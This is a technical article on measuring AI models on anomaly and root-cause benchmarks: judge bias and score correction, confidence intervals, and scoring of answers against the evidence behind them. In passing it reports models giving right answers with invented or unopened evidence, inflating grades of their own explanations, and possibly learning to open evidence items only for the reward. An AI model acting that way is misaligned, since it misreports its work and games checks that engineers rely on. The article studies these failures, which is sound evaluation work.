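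Researchers can rule out a preference for length by comparing texts of equal length. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that merges the reasoning of several models and picks out the steps with the most support. In a blind comparison of two equally long lines of reasoning for the same answer, the judge preferred the better-supported one with a probability of 0.61.

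Confident wording is harder to separate from correctness. In TSQueryBench, the hedged explanations were the wrong ones, so a judge that favors confident prose would have graded them well. It could grade real answers badly, since a model can state a wrong cause confidently.

None of these studies varies length or confidence while keeping the facts the same, but a builder can easily do so. Suppose the engineer writes 20 wrong explanations of the outage, each in a short plain version and a long confident one. If the judge passes 8 of the plain versions and 13 of the confident ones, it is partly grading the writing style. The same comparison with 20 right explanations would show whether models lose credit for plain wording.

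Testing whether a judge favors its own model family requires real answers from several families, with human grades for each. If the judge belongs to one of the families in the test, the builder can add a judge from another family and publish both sets of grades. Agreement between the two judges isn't independent confirmation, because they may share errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig point to 2025 research in which frontier models often made the same mistakes.

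### Correcting the score

A builder who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of right explanations that it passes, and t its specificity, the share of wrong explanations that it rejects. If the true share of right explanations is θ, the judge passes

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

of them. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. For the shop, if p is 0.70, s is 0.90 and t is 0.60, then θ = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The counts are consistent with this. If 180 of 300 explanations (60%) are right, the judge passes 162 of them and 48 of the 120 wrong ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

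This judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 70%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 85%, so a true gap of 30 points would look like a gap of 15.

The values of s and t have to come from explanations that people have graded, preferably real answers graded without seeing the judge's verdict. The 50 altered reference explanations are useful for finding weaknesses, but a judge may catch planted errors more or less often than real ones. Two engineers should grade each explanation, and the builder should report how well they agree, for instance as Cohen's kappa. Lee and colleagues treat the human grade as the truth, so any mistake the engineers make carries over into the correction.

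Even good human grades leave s and t uncertain. Suppose the engineers found 50 right and 50 wrong explanations, of which the judge passed 45 and rejected 30 respectively. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

where n is the number of explanations that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right ones that people graded. With n = 300 and m₀ = m₁ = 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 78%. Letting the judge grade thousands more answers would narrow it only to about 45% to 75%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human grades.

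The engineers would have done better to ignore the judge and grade 100 random answers by the model under test, which would have given them a score of 60% with a margin of about 10 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human grading alone, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. If s and t are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the judge to be the better choice, and even then only for models that are right about half the time. At 0.90, the judge is better for true scores between 17% and 83%. Lee's team tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

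### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Measuring s and t once and reusing them for every model would save work. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid even if the models differ in how often they are right, provided that the judge treats a right or wrong answer the same way whichever model wrote it.

A judge's error rates can easily differ between models. Suppose models A and B both explain 60% of the outages correctly, and the judge passes 90% of each model's correct explanations. A's mistakes are blatant, such as blaming a service that doesn't exist, and the judge rejects 80% of them. B's mistakes are subtle, such as blaming an expired domain when the real cause was an expired certificate, and the judge rejects only 40% of them.

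| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 78% | 16 |
| Corrected with t = 0.60 for both | 44% | 76% | 32 |
| Corrected with each model's own t | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The shared correction divides by s + t − 1, which is 0.5 here, so it doubles the false gap. With a less accurate judge, the divisor is smaller and the correction magnifies such a mistake more.

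Fiedler found this in real data. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 12.7 points lower, and applying the same correction to both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. The sum s + t − 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In mathematics, the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction still turned a near tie into a deficit of 8.9 points.

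The safer course is to have people grade some answers from every model. Fiedler got the best results from a method that starts with those human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = h + λ(p₂ − p₁)

Here h is the share of human-graded answers marked correct, p₁ is the judge's pass rate on those same answers, p₂ is its pass rate on the model's other answers, and λ is a weight that is closer to zero when the judge is poor. Suppose engineers grade 100 of a model's 300 answers and mark 62 correct. The judge passes 72 of those 100 and 69% of the other 200. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.62 + 0.5 × (0.69 − 0.72) = 0.605. The judge's leniency raises both pass rates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

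On the biology questions, this method put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval still excluded that figure. When the judge is that poor, the builder needs a better judge or more human grades. Model-specific correction can also change a ranking. On LADBench's pictures, it moved Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

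Even with a perfect grader, a score varies with the choice of cases. For a share p of n independent cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 70% on 300 cases, that is 70% ± 5 points.

Comparing two models by whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because both models answered the same cases. Suppose model A scores 72% and model B 68% on 300 cases, a lead of 12 cases. On most of the 300, A and B are both right or both wrong. Only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong help show which model is better.

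| | Only A right | Only B right | Lead with 95% interval | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models rarely disagree | 16 | 4 | 4 points (1 to 7) | 0.01 |
| The models often disagree | 56 | 44 | 4 points (−3 to 11) | 0.27 |

The McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. The separate scores and their intervals are the same in both rows, so a reader given only 72% and 68% could not tell the rows apart.

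Parulekar and colleagues used this test to compare their method with a simple majority vote among the same models. On questions of law, science and medicine, their method was right and the vote wrong 58 times, while the vote was right and their method wrong 33 times (p = 0.011). But they ran every question three times and counted each run separately. Runs of the same question tend to have similar results, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value implies.

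Anomaly benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale, because many cases come from the same system. A model that can read one shop's log format will do well on all of that shop's outages. If 300 cases come from ten systems with 30 cases each, and results within a system have a correlation r of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9

The margin then grows from about 5 points to about 10. Renamed or shifted versions of one outage also belong in one group. A simple way to account for this grouping is to redraw whole systems at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and see how much the score varies. With only ten systems, the resulting interval is still rough.

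The medical part of the study by Mancoridis and Hitzig shows how much clustering can affect the uncertainty of an estimate. They found that models that agreed more with their own earlier output also reproduced more mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The estimate uses 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, but only about ten models. Its standard error was 0.224 when they allowed for similarity among results for the same concept, and 0.533 when they also allowed for similarity among results from the same model. The p-value rose from below 0.000001 to 0.036.

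### Leads that hold on only some systems

Engineers want to know which model is best on their own system, but leaderboards usually rank models by their average score across several systems. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) tested how reliable such averages are in root-cause analysis. They reran 16 diagnosis programs, none of them a language model, on 11 systems or traffic scenarios from the benchmarks OpenRCA, RCAEval and PetShop.

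The spread of one program's average lead over another is the standard deviation of that lead across a benchmark's systems. Of 15 average leads between published programs that were larger than their spread, 14 held on every system. Of the 8 that were smaller, 6 reversed on at least one system. In PetShop, for example, the program RCD led the program BARO by 13.5 points on average but lost to it by 15.4 points in the scenario with heavy traffic.

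Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because each benchmark has only three or four systems. With so few values, none can lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from their average, so a lead that averages more than 1.5 times its standard deviation across systems can't reverse on any system.

The rule did not help predict results on systems left out of the average. Hu and colleagues left out one system at a time, ranked the programs on the others, and checked whether the higher of each two neighbours in the ranking also won on the omitted system. The higher program lost in 8 of 36 comparisons. It lost in 4 of the 19 where its lead exceeded the spread on the remaining systems, and in 4 of the other 17. A large lead with a small spread therefore describes only the systems in the benchmark, and a team with a different system still has to run its own test.

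The audit also found technical faults that changed results without causing an error message. For some cases, RCAEval supplies both a raw and a reduced table of measurements. On one application, a program called CIRCA beat RCD by 31.5 points with the reduced table but lost by 9.6 points with the raw one. Another program relied on a function missing from a newer version of a software library, and with that version it returned its input columns in their original order as its diagnosis. On another application, a duplicated column heading in 50 input tables made CIRCA do the same in 49 cases. After Hu and colleagues removed the duplicate, CIRCA's accuracy on that application rose from 43% to 67%.

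Failed runs also cause confusion. One program crashed on 17 of 90 cases. Its published accuracy of 66% matches the new runs only if those cases are excluded, and its accuracy over all 90 was 53%. Language models can also fail by refusing, running out of time or returning an answer that the grading code can't read. The same is true of models used as judges. Biskupski and Kleber found that Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets in its verdicts, so they made their parser more tolerant to avoid excluding the model. However a builder counts such failures, the same rule must apply to every model.

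### What to publish

Hu and colleagues checked 23 papers on root-cause analysis. All 17 that tested more than one system gave a score for each. But none of the 21 whose published material they could reach included the case-by-case results needed to recompute the main comparisons. For others to check a score on an anomaly benchmark, its builder has to publish:

1. the raw score, the corrected score and the method of correction
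2. a confidence interval, with a note on whether it covers the choice of cases, the human grades, repeated runs, or all three
3. the judge's exact version, prompt, settings and rubric
4. the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each tested model, with the number of human-graded explanations and the agreement between the people who graded them
5. the number of cases and of systems, and each model's score on each system
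6. for every claimed lead, the number of cases that only one of the two models got right, and the system on which the lead is smallest or reversed
7. the number of failed or unreadable answers and how they counted
8. the exact input files and software versions
9. every model's answer to every case, with the judge's verdict and any human grade.

The last two items conflict with keeping cases private, since an answer that quotes the payment log and names the certificate reveals the case. The builder can still publish a table with a neutral number for each case, the system it came from, and the verdict on each model's answer. Readers can use this table to recompute the raw scores, the intervals and the paired comparisons. The builder can publish the inputs and full answers when the cases are retired.

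## Scoring the answer and its evidence separately

If a model names the right cause in 60 of 100 outages and writes a sound explanation in 60, these could be the same 60 outages, or the two groups could overlap in as few as 20. With an overlap of 20, two thirds of the right answers would come with bad explanations. The totals are the same in both cases, so a benchmark builder has to count how often each combination of answer and explanation occurs.

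| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | "Expired certificate", citing the failed calls and the error in the payment log | "Expired certificate", citing a log entry that does not exist |
| **Answer wrong** | "Checkout service", although the text describes the payment certificate's expiry correctly | "Overloaded server", citing a rush of customers that never happened |

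The builder hopes for a right answer with a right explanation. A right answer with a wrong explanation gets full marks only if the test grades only labels. If the answer is wrong but the explanation is right, the model found the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or filled in the form incorrectly. An engineer who reads the explanation may still repair the right thing. If both are wrong, the model may have searched in the wrong place or misread what it found.

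"Wrong" can mean that an explanation contains a false statement or that it lacks necessary evidence. Researchers have used both meanings, with very different results.

### Right answers at the rate of a coin toss

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open omnimodal models, which process video, sound and text together, on 500 movie clips of one to five minutes. For each clip, a model had to label four descriptions of something visible or audible "true" or "false" and explain each answer in one or two sentences. Two descriptions were accurate, and two had one altered detail, such as a blue shirt instead of a maroon one. A judge model, Qwen3.5 27B, then checked whether each explanation identified the relevant evidence.

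The most extreme result came from MiniCPM-o 2.6:

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 18.9% | 33.2% |
| **Answer wrong** | 0% | 47.9% |

Nearly two thirds of its right answers had wrong explanations. But it was right only 52.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so most of those right answers were probably luck. The other models (OLA, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Video-SALMONN-2, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, OmniVinci and Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni) were right 51% to 55% of the time. Between 1.9% and 18.2% of all their answers were right but had wrong explanations.

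A low figure isn't necessarily a good sign. Video-SALMONN-2's was 6.7%, but it accepted 97% of the accurate descriptions and 93% of the altered ones. A model that answers "true" to nearly everything can explain its right answers by repeating the description, because the description is accurate whenever "true" is the right answer. Qwen3-Omni had the lowest figure, 1.9%, although it rejected three quarters of the accurate descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues treat that result as partial evidence because the judge came from the same model family as the program that wrote the questions.

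The judge found no right explanation for any of the eight models' roughly 7,500 wrong answers, a result that also needs checking. The researchers attribute it partly to the task, since a model that notices an altered detail is unlikely to accept the description. But a model could easily reject an accurate description by mistake and still describe the scene correctly. The judge may have marked down every explanation attached to a wrong answer. A builder can test for this by writing a few correct explanations by hand, attaching them to wrong answers, and giving them to the judge.

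### Scoring the evidence a model opened

A written explanation may not show all the evidence a model used. *EvaOmni* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, also requires models to identify the video and audio segments that support each answer, and compares them with segments marked by experts. But a model could guess the answer and look for a suitable segment afterwards. When a model investigates with tools, the software can log every item the model opens, which gives the builder a better record.

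In DataTrace, Kwok and colleagues use such logs to compute evidence recall (the share of the evidence path that the model opened) and evidence precision (the share of opened items that lie on the path). A right answer counts as unsupported if evidence recall is below 0.5. The conditional unsupported rate is the share of right answers that are unsupported:

conditional unsupported rate = unsupported right answers / all right answers

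The web shop's evidence path has three items, so a model that opens only the order count has a recall of 1/3. If it answers "expired certificate", its answer is correct but unsupported. If it also opens the call trace, its recall rises to 2/3 and the same answer counts as supported, even though neither item mentions a certificate. The threshold therefore catches models that opened very little of the evidence, but a model can pass it without opening the decisive item.

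In an example from Kwok and colleagues, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplied the previous day's exchange rates. One model inspects the exchange rates and payments and traces how they feed into the revenue figure. Another reads only the dashboard figure and a build log, then guesses. Both name the right table, but only the first has enough evidence. (The researchers give the guesser a recall of 1/3. By their own definition it should be 0, since neither item it read is on the path they list, but the answer is unsupported either way.)

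They ran seven models, which they class as proprietary, on 64 tasks twice each.

| Model | Right answers out of 128 | Of these, unsupported | Conditional unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 13 | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81 | 14 | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 | 12 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53 | 9 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 9 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 4 | 16% |

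Mean accuracy was 48%, and the mean unsupported rate was 18%. More accurate models did not clearly give better-supported answers. The most and least accurate models had almost the same unsupported rate. Grok's rate was higher, but it comes from 9 of only 39 answers, so chance could explain the difference.

The wording of the task mattered much more. All 75 unsupported right answers came from tasks where the symptom was an explicit error, such as a failed build, and they made up 23% of the right answers in those tasks. When a figure was wrong but nothing had raised an error, all 105 right answers had enough evidence.

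The likely reason is that an error message can reveal the cause. In a pilot test with renamed columns, the build error included the name of the affected column. GPT-5 got every case right, but 92% of its answers were unsupported. Hiding the logs hardly changed how often models found the fault, as long as the symptom was still worded precisely. When the researchers also made the symptom vague, both accuracy and lucky guessing fell. For the shop, "orders have dropped" is therefore a better question than "checkout reports a certificate problem".

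Kwok and colleagues also used evidence recall to train a model. They had Qwen3 30B attempt each training task several times and rewarded right answers for covering more of the path. On a separate set of about 500 cases, the share of right answers that were supported rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. The accuracy gain is more interesting, because a model rewarded for opening items may learn to open them without using them. The model did much worse when it was trained to imitate example reference paths. It was right only 17.1% of the time, and 52% of its right answers were unsupported.

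It's unclear how far the improvement extends to stronger models. A related training procedure raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6 27B by only 2 points, to 60.6%, and left its unsupported rate at 13%.

### Tracing a known fault forwards

An evidence path is useful only if somebody has labelled it correctly. The original OpenRCA labelled the root cause but not the route from there to the symptom. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, add this route to 500 cases with injected faults. They work forwards from the known cause to its effects. For the web shop, this would go as follows:

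1. Start with the fault that the engineer injected, the payment certificate that expired at 14:00.
2. Check whether the payment service shows the expected effect, in this case certificate errors from 14:00 on.
3. Check the services that depend on payment. Checkout's calls fail from the same moment.
4. Continue until the reported symptom, the fall in orders, and keep only the links that the data confirm.

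Working backwards from the fall in orders is harder because it means considering a new checkout release, a slow database and everything else that changed around 14:00. Someone who starts with the certificate only has to decide whether its expiry affected the next service. Forward labelling can still pick up coincidences, for instance if the search service slowed down at 14:01 for an unrelated reason. A second run of the test copy with a valid certificate would help rule these out.

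Eleven frontier models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases on average. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. If the last two figures are shares of all cases, as the wording suggests, about one in five diagnoses that named a correct service lacked a verified path.

Fang and colleagues emphasise this 14.5-point gap, but the 55-point gap between naming at least one correct service and naming the exact set is far larger. A model can name at least one correct service by listing several suspects, which does little to help an engineer decide what to repair first. A builder who accepts answers with only one correct service should also publish the average number of services named.

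### Allowing more than one route

Scoring against a single reference path can penalise a good investigation. In the shop, a model might reach the cause by an equally sound route without ever opening the payment log. It could see from the certificate itself that it expired at 14:00, and find in checkout's settings that checkout refuses expired certificates.

*Cloud-OpsBench* allows for such alternatives. Its researchers injected 57 types of fault into two live test applications, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. After confirming that a fault had taken effect, they ran the diagnostic commands an agent might use and saved the replies, on average 599 per case for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket system. The models under test query these snapshots, so they all investigate the same outage, whereas on a live system the same fault can be worse in one run than in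 another. But a model gets an error or an empty reply if the snapshot doesn't cover its query.

Each of the 754 cases has an evidence graph, which joins the necessary facts by "and" and "or". For our web shop, it might be:

failed calls AND [certificate error in the log OR (expiry date AND checkout's refusal of expired certificates)]

The evidence is complete if the model has seen enough to make the whole expression true. There is also a partial score, in which "and" takes the average of its parts and "or" takes the best alternative. A model that has seen the failed calls and the expiry date, but not checkout's settings or the error in the log, scores

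[1 + max(0, (1 + 0)/2)] / 2 = 0.75

and its evidence is incomplete.

The researchers tested eleven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and five Qwen models. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it identified both the component and the type of fault. The table shows two of the models. Values marked ≈ are calculated from rounded totals.

| Model and system | Right, complete evidence | Right, incomplete evidence | Wrong, complete evidence | Wrong, incomplete evidence |
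|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, online shop | ≈35% | 33.1% | 3.9% | ≈28% |
| GPT-5, ticket system | ≈39% | 29.4% | 1.5% | ≈31% |
| Qwen3 14B, online shop | ≈33% | 9.2% | 21.7% | ≈36% |
| Qwen3 14B, ticket system | ≈21% | 3.9% | 18.1% | ≈57% |

GPT-5 usually stopped early. On the online shop, it took an average of 5.6 steps, including submitting its answer. Qwen3 14B took about 14 steps and repeated a quarter of its queries. It often found everything it needed and then gave the wrong diagnosis. A developer could not tell from accuracy alone that GPT-5 needs to check more before answering, or that Qwen3 14B needs to interpret its findings better.

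### Separating recognition from explanation

Another way to find out where a model fails is to ask about the same anomaly at several levels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Video-HOCA*, did this with videos of physically impossible events. In one, coffee keeps pouring into a cup but the level doesn't rise. Models had four tasks:

1. decide whether a video is physically plausible
2. assign the anomaly to one of nine categories, such as mechanics or optics
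3. choose the correct description from several similar ones
4. describe the anomaly and explain what should have happened instead.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 models without their extended reasoning modes: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, and models from the Qwen, InternVL and GLM families. Most had an F1 between 75 and 88 when judging plausibility, but their macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories, was mostly below 50 when identifying categories. The researchers conclude that the models are better at recognizing anomalies than at explaining them.

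These scores exaggerate the gap because guessing is right half the time on plausibility but only one time in nine on categories. The categories are also hard for people to apply. Three annotators agreed fairly well on whether an anomaly concerned an object itself or its relation to other things (a kappa of 0.71), but only moderately on the nine categories. The results include no human score for this task, so they don't show how much better a careful person would do.

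Choosing a category for an anomaly is also different from explaining it. Qwen3.5 35B A3B scored 84.6 on plausibility and no more than 22 on categories, but between 61 and 76 out of 100 on written explanations. People scored 81. A model may understand that coffee should fill a cup and still choose the wrong category for the anomaly. The written explanations are better evidence of a model's understanding of the physics, even though another model graded them.

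### Sixteen reasoning failures

Evidence scores show what a model failed to look at, but not how it used the evidence it did look at. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* lists 16 kinds of failure found in records of models diagnosing cloud outages. The researchers developed the list by reading 170 outputs in several rounds.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting events in the wrong order; claiming an unsupported causal link; relying on weak evidence; fixing on one hypothesis too early; committing a logical fallacy; contradicting oneself |
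| Diagnosis | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy; picking evidence arbitrarily |
| Procedure | Ignoring evidence against an earlier claim; treating imagined tool output as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; miscalculating |

In the web shop, a model that blames checkout because checkout logged the failed calls has mistaken the component that logged the symptom for its cause. If it still blames checkout after reading the certificate error, it has also ignored evidence against its earlier claim.

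The study covered six open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 3 32B, Command R+ and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 checked 3,073 of their records for the 16 failures. Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis, repeating steps, picking evidence arbitrarily and ignoring contrary evidence. When one of these was present, correct answers were at least 15 percentage points less common. That doesn't prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, because a difficult outage may make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly.

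Oddly, models relied on weak evidence and blamed the reporting component more often in records with right answers. The researchers attribute this to their counting method. Each model had to offer three hypotheses, and a record counted as correct if any of them was right. A model that was sure of the certificate explanation might have filled its list with two poorly supported guesses, so the record would contain both a right answer and a reasoning failure. A benchmark builder who accepts several hypotheses should therefore grade the evidence for each one separately.

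### Asking for reasons can change the answer

Zhou and Yu found that prompting models to reason step by step did not improve anomaly detection, and scores generally fell. They generated series with four kinds of anomaly and asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2-Llama3-76B to mark the anomalous stretches. In one condition, the model answered directly. In the other, it first had to describe the normal pattern, then find departures from it, and then decide whether these were anomalies.

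Zhou and Yu warn that the models may still have used some reasoning, because they may process a series in a way that written steps don't capture. The models are also old, and their makers had not trained them to reason at length before answering. Liu and colleagues found that newer models' reasoning modes improved results on impossible videos, and that longer output alone did not explain the gains. The 2025 result may therefore not hold for current models.

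Asking a model for reasons can also change its answers without changing its accuracy much. When Qwen2.5-Omni judged the movie descriptions without being asked for an explanation, it accepted 97% of the accurate ones and 96% of the altered ones. When Nguyen and colleagues also asked for a short explanation, the model accepted only 32% of the accurate descriptions and 22% of the altered ones, but its accuracy rose only from 51% to 55%.

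If engineers will use a model without asking for explanations, a test that requires explanations may measure quite different behaviour. The builder can run a sample of cases with and without that requirement and count how many individual answers change.

### What incomplete evidence proves

The completeness of a model's evidence does not reliably show whether the model reasoned well or guessed.

A model can open the right evidence without using it. On DataTrace, Gemini 3.5 Flash opened an average of 84% of the items on the evidence path but named the right cause in only a fifth of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 69% and was right in nearly two thirds. A model can also reach full recall by opening everything. If the shop's input is the order count, the call trace and twelve service logs, and three of these 14 items are on the evidence path, opening them all gives a recall of 1 and a precision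 of 3/14. Low precision reveals this, but a model that opens only the right three items may still have settled on the certificate as its answer before reading any of them.

Changing the evidence is a better test. The variants with a changed cause, which help expose memorised answers, also work here. If a model still answers "expired certificate" when the log shows a full disk, it is not relying on the log. Kwok and colleagues have tried a related test, in which they hide evidence, but only in a small pilot.

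Evidence can also be marked incomplete because of a flaw in the reference. DataTrace accepts one path per task, and in 7 of its 64 tasks a model that follows a single shortest route can fall below the threshold. With two attempts per task, this could affect up to 14 of each model's 128 results. GPT-5.6 Sol had 13 unsupported right answers, so its rate of 15% could be considerably too high if many of them came from those seven tasks. *Cloud-OpsBench* allows alternatives, and its researchers rarely found that a valid route was missing. In 22 of the 100 right diagnoses they examined, the evidence did not rule out other faults, but usually the model had stopped at a revealing error message.

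Stopping there can be reasonable. Three cases from *Cloud-OpsBench* all count as right with incomplete evidence, but the evidence is much better in some than in others:

- A service had no working copies attached to it, and its settings told it to look for copies labelled "shipping_service". The model correctly reported a mismatch without checking that the real label was "shippingservice".
- An application tried to reach its MySQL database on port 34001 and got no connection. The model correctly blamed the port without looking up that the database used 3306.
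- A product catalogue's response time rose from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The model blamed a delay in the program code but never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause.

An experienced engineer might accept the first two diagnoses because the underscore is a strong clue and 3306 is MySQL's usual port. In the third case, a slow network or an overloaded processor could also have caused the delay, so the model made a lucky guess. Giving all three diagnoses the same label hides this difference.

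How much evidence an engineer needs also depends on the repair. Suppose the failed calls make an expired certificate 90% likely, and renewing it takes 5 minutes. Renewing at once wastes those 5 minutes in one outage out of ten, or half a minute on average. Checking first adds 10 minutes every time, which means about 67 more lost orders at 400 an hour. The engineer should therefore renew the certificate without checking. If the repair meant restoring the order database from last night's backup and losing today's orders, the 10-minute check would be worth doing.

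*Cloud-OpsBench* withholds full credit from models that stop early, on the grounds that engineers should verify the faulty part before they repair it. The rule makes sense for risky repairs but is too strict for a certificate that anyone can renew safely.

A builder can check whether the rule is too strict for the shop by taking 50 right answers with incomplete evidence and giving an engineer only the items the model opened, without the model's answer or the label. If the engineer also concludes that the certificate expired, and can say why the other likely causes don't fit, the model had enough evidence. If the engineer can't tell, the model probably guessed. The engineer's reasons matter as much as the answer, because prior knowledge could also help the engineer guess the cause.

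### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The studies' figures appear to measure the same thing. The table converts them to shares of all answers and shares of right answers. For Fang and colleagues, it assumes both published figures are shares of all cases.

| Study and models | A right answer is | Support is inadequate if | Share of all answers | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
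| Nguyen and colleagues, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | the correct choice of "true" or "false" | a judge model finds the explanation wrong | 33.2% | 64% |
| Kwok and colleagues, seven models | the exact faulty object | the model opened less than half of the path | 8% | 17% |
| Fang and colleagues, eleven models | at least one faulty service | no verified path links it to the symptom | 14.5% | 19% |
| *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 on the online shop | the component and type of fault | any necessary fact is missing | 33.1% | 49% |

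(For Kwok and colleagues, the 17% pools all right answers. Their 18% is the average of the seven models' rates.)

MiniCPM-o 2.6 and GPT-5 both have about 33% in the first of the two percentage columns, but the two figures aren't comparable. MiniCPM-o was right about as often as a coin toss would be, and a judge model found its explanations wrong. GPT-5 had to choose among many components and 57 types of fault, and a single missing check could make its evidence count as incomplete.

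The figures of 49% for GPT-5 and 17% for the seven newer models also don't show that GPT-5 guesses more, because they rest on different standards of evidence. In the web shop, a model that opens the order count and the call trace but not the payment log has seen two thirds of the path. Kwok and colleagues would count its right answer as supported, while *Cloud-OpsBench* would count its evidence as incomplete.

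The software around a model also affects the result. *Cloud-OpsBench* tested GLM-5.1 in five agent programs with a limit of 50 tool calls. On the online shop, two of these programs both reached 84% accuracy. The evidence was complete in 68% of cases with the one that had the model review its own diagnosis, and in 81% with the other, a coding agent called OpenCode. An unsupported rate therefore describes a model together with its tools, instructions and step limit.

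To compare two models, the builder has to hold all of these constant, along with the cases and the rule for adequate evidence. It also helps to publish all four counts for each model on each system, so that readers can divide by all answers to see how often an engineer will receive an unsupported diagnosis, or by the right answers to judge how far to trust a right one.

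## What a high explanation score does not show

Suppose a model's explanations of the shop's outages average 4.5 out of 5. That score alone does not show that the explanations are right, that they describe how the model reached its answers, or that the model will do as well on new kinds of outage.

### Convincing explanations can be wrong

Survey telescopes photograph the same patches of sky repeatedly, and software subtracts an old image from each new one. Whatever remains may be a real event, such as an exploding star, or a "bogus" one, such as a satellite trail. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro used the old image, the new one and the difference to classify each candidate as real or bogus, and explained its choice. With 15 worked examples per telescope, it averaged 93% accuracy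 across three telescopes. Twelve astronomers rated its explanations of 200 candidates above 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant almost entirely correct and 5 meant perfectly coherent.

These ratings carry some information about correctness, since explanations of correct classifications tended to score higher. But the astronomers judged how well the text described the images, and a good description can fit several causes. "A round point of light has appeared where the old image shows nothing" can be true of a supernova or a passing asteroid. The 93% doesn't measure whether Gemini can tell those two apart, because Gemini only had to separate real from bogus.

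*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families, some with extended reasoning, on 1,500 alerts from a survey of the northern sky. The alerts included 300 each of bogus detections, asteroids, supernovae, variable stars and active galactic nuclei (unusually bright centres of galaxies). For each alert, the models received the images and 19 measurements, read back six of the measurements, explained the alert and classified it.

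Every configuration repeated the measurements without error, but accuracy on the five classes ranged from 8% to 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The 8% came from a small Qwen model that apparently ran out of tokens on most alerts, and the next lowest accuracy was 22%. The models also graded their own explanations from 0 to 5, and 11 of the 13 configurations gave over 90% of their explanations an average of 4 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all of its explanations but classified 42% of the alerts correctly.

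Since the models graded themselves, this doesn't show that astronomers would have been fooled. On one alert, an asteroid, five astronomers graded the explanations too. They gave 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7, which had the right class, and 2.2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote that the light was absent from the old image and then argued for a variable star because the light was already there. Across 12 configurations, the models' self-grades had almost no correlation with the astronomers' grades. One alert is very little evidence, but here the astronomers noticed errors that the models' self-grading missed.

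Chen and colleagues also report that the best models beat human accuracy, which they put at about 31%. That figure comes from five astronomers who each classified the same 15 alerts, and 23 of their 75 answers matched the labels. Eight answers were "Don't Know", which counted as wrong. Excluding them raises the figure to 34%. The best astronomer got 7 of the 15 right and the best model got 8. The published class counts for these 15 alerts add up to 16, so there is a mistake somewhere.

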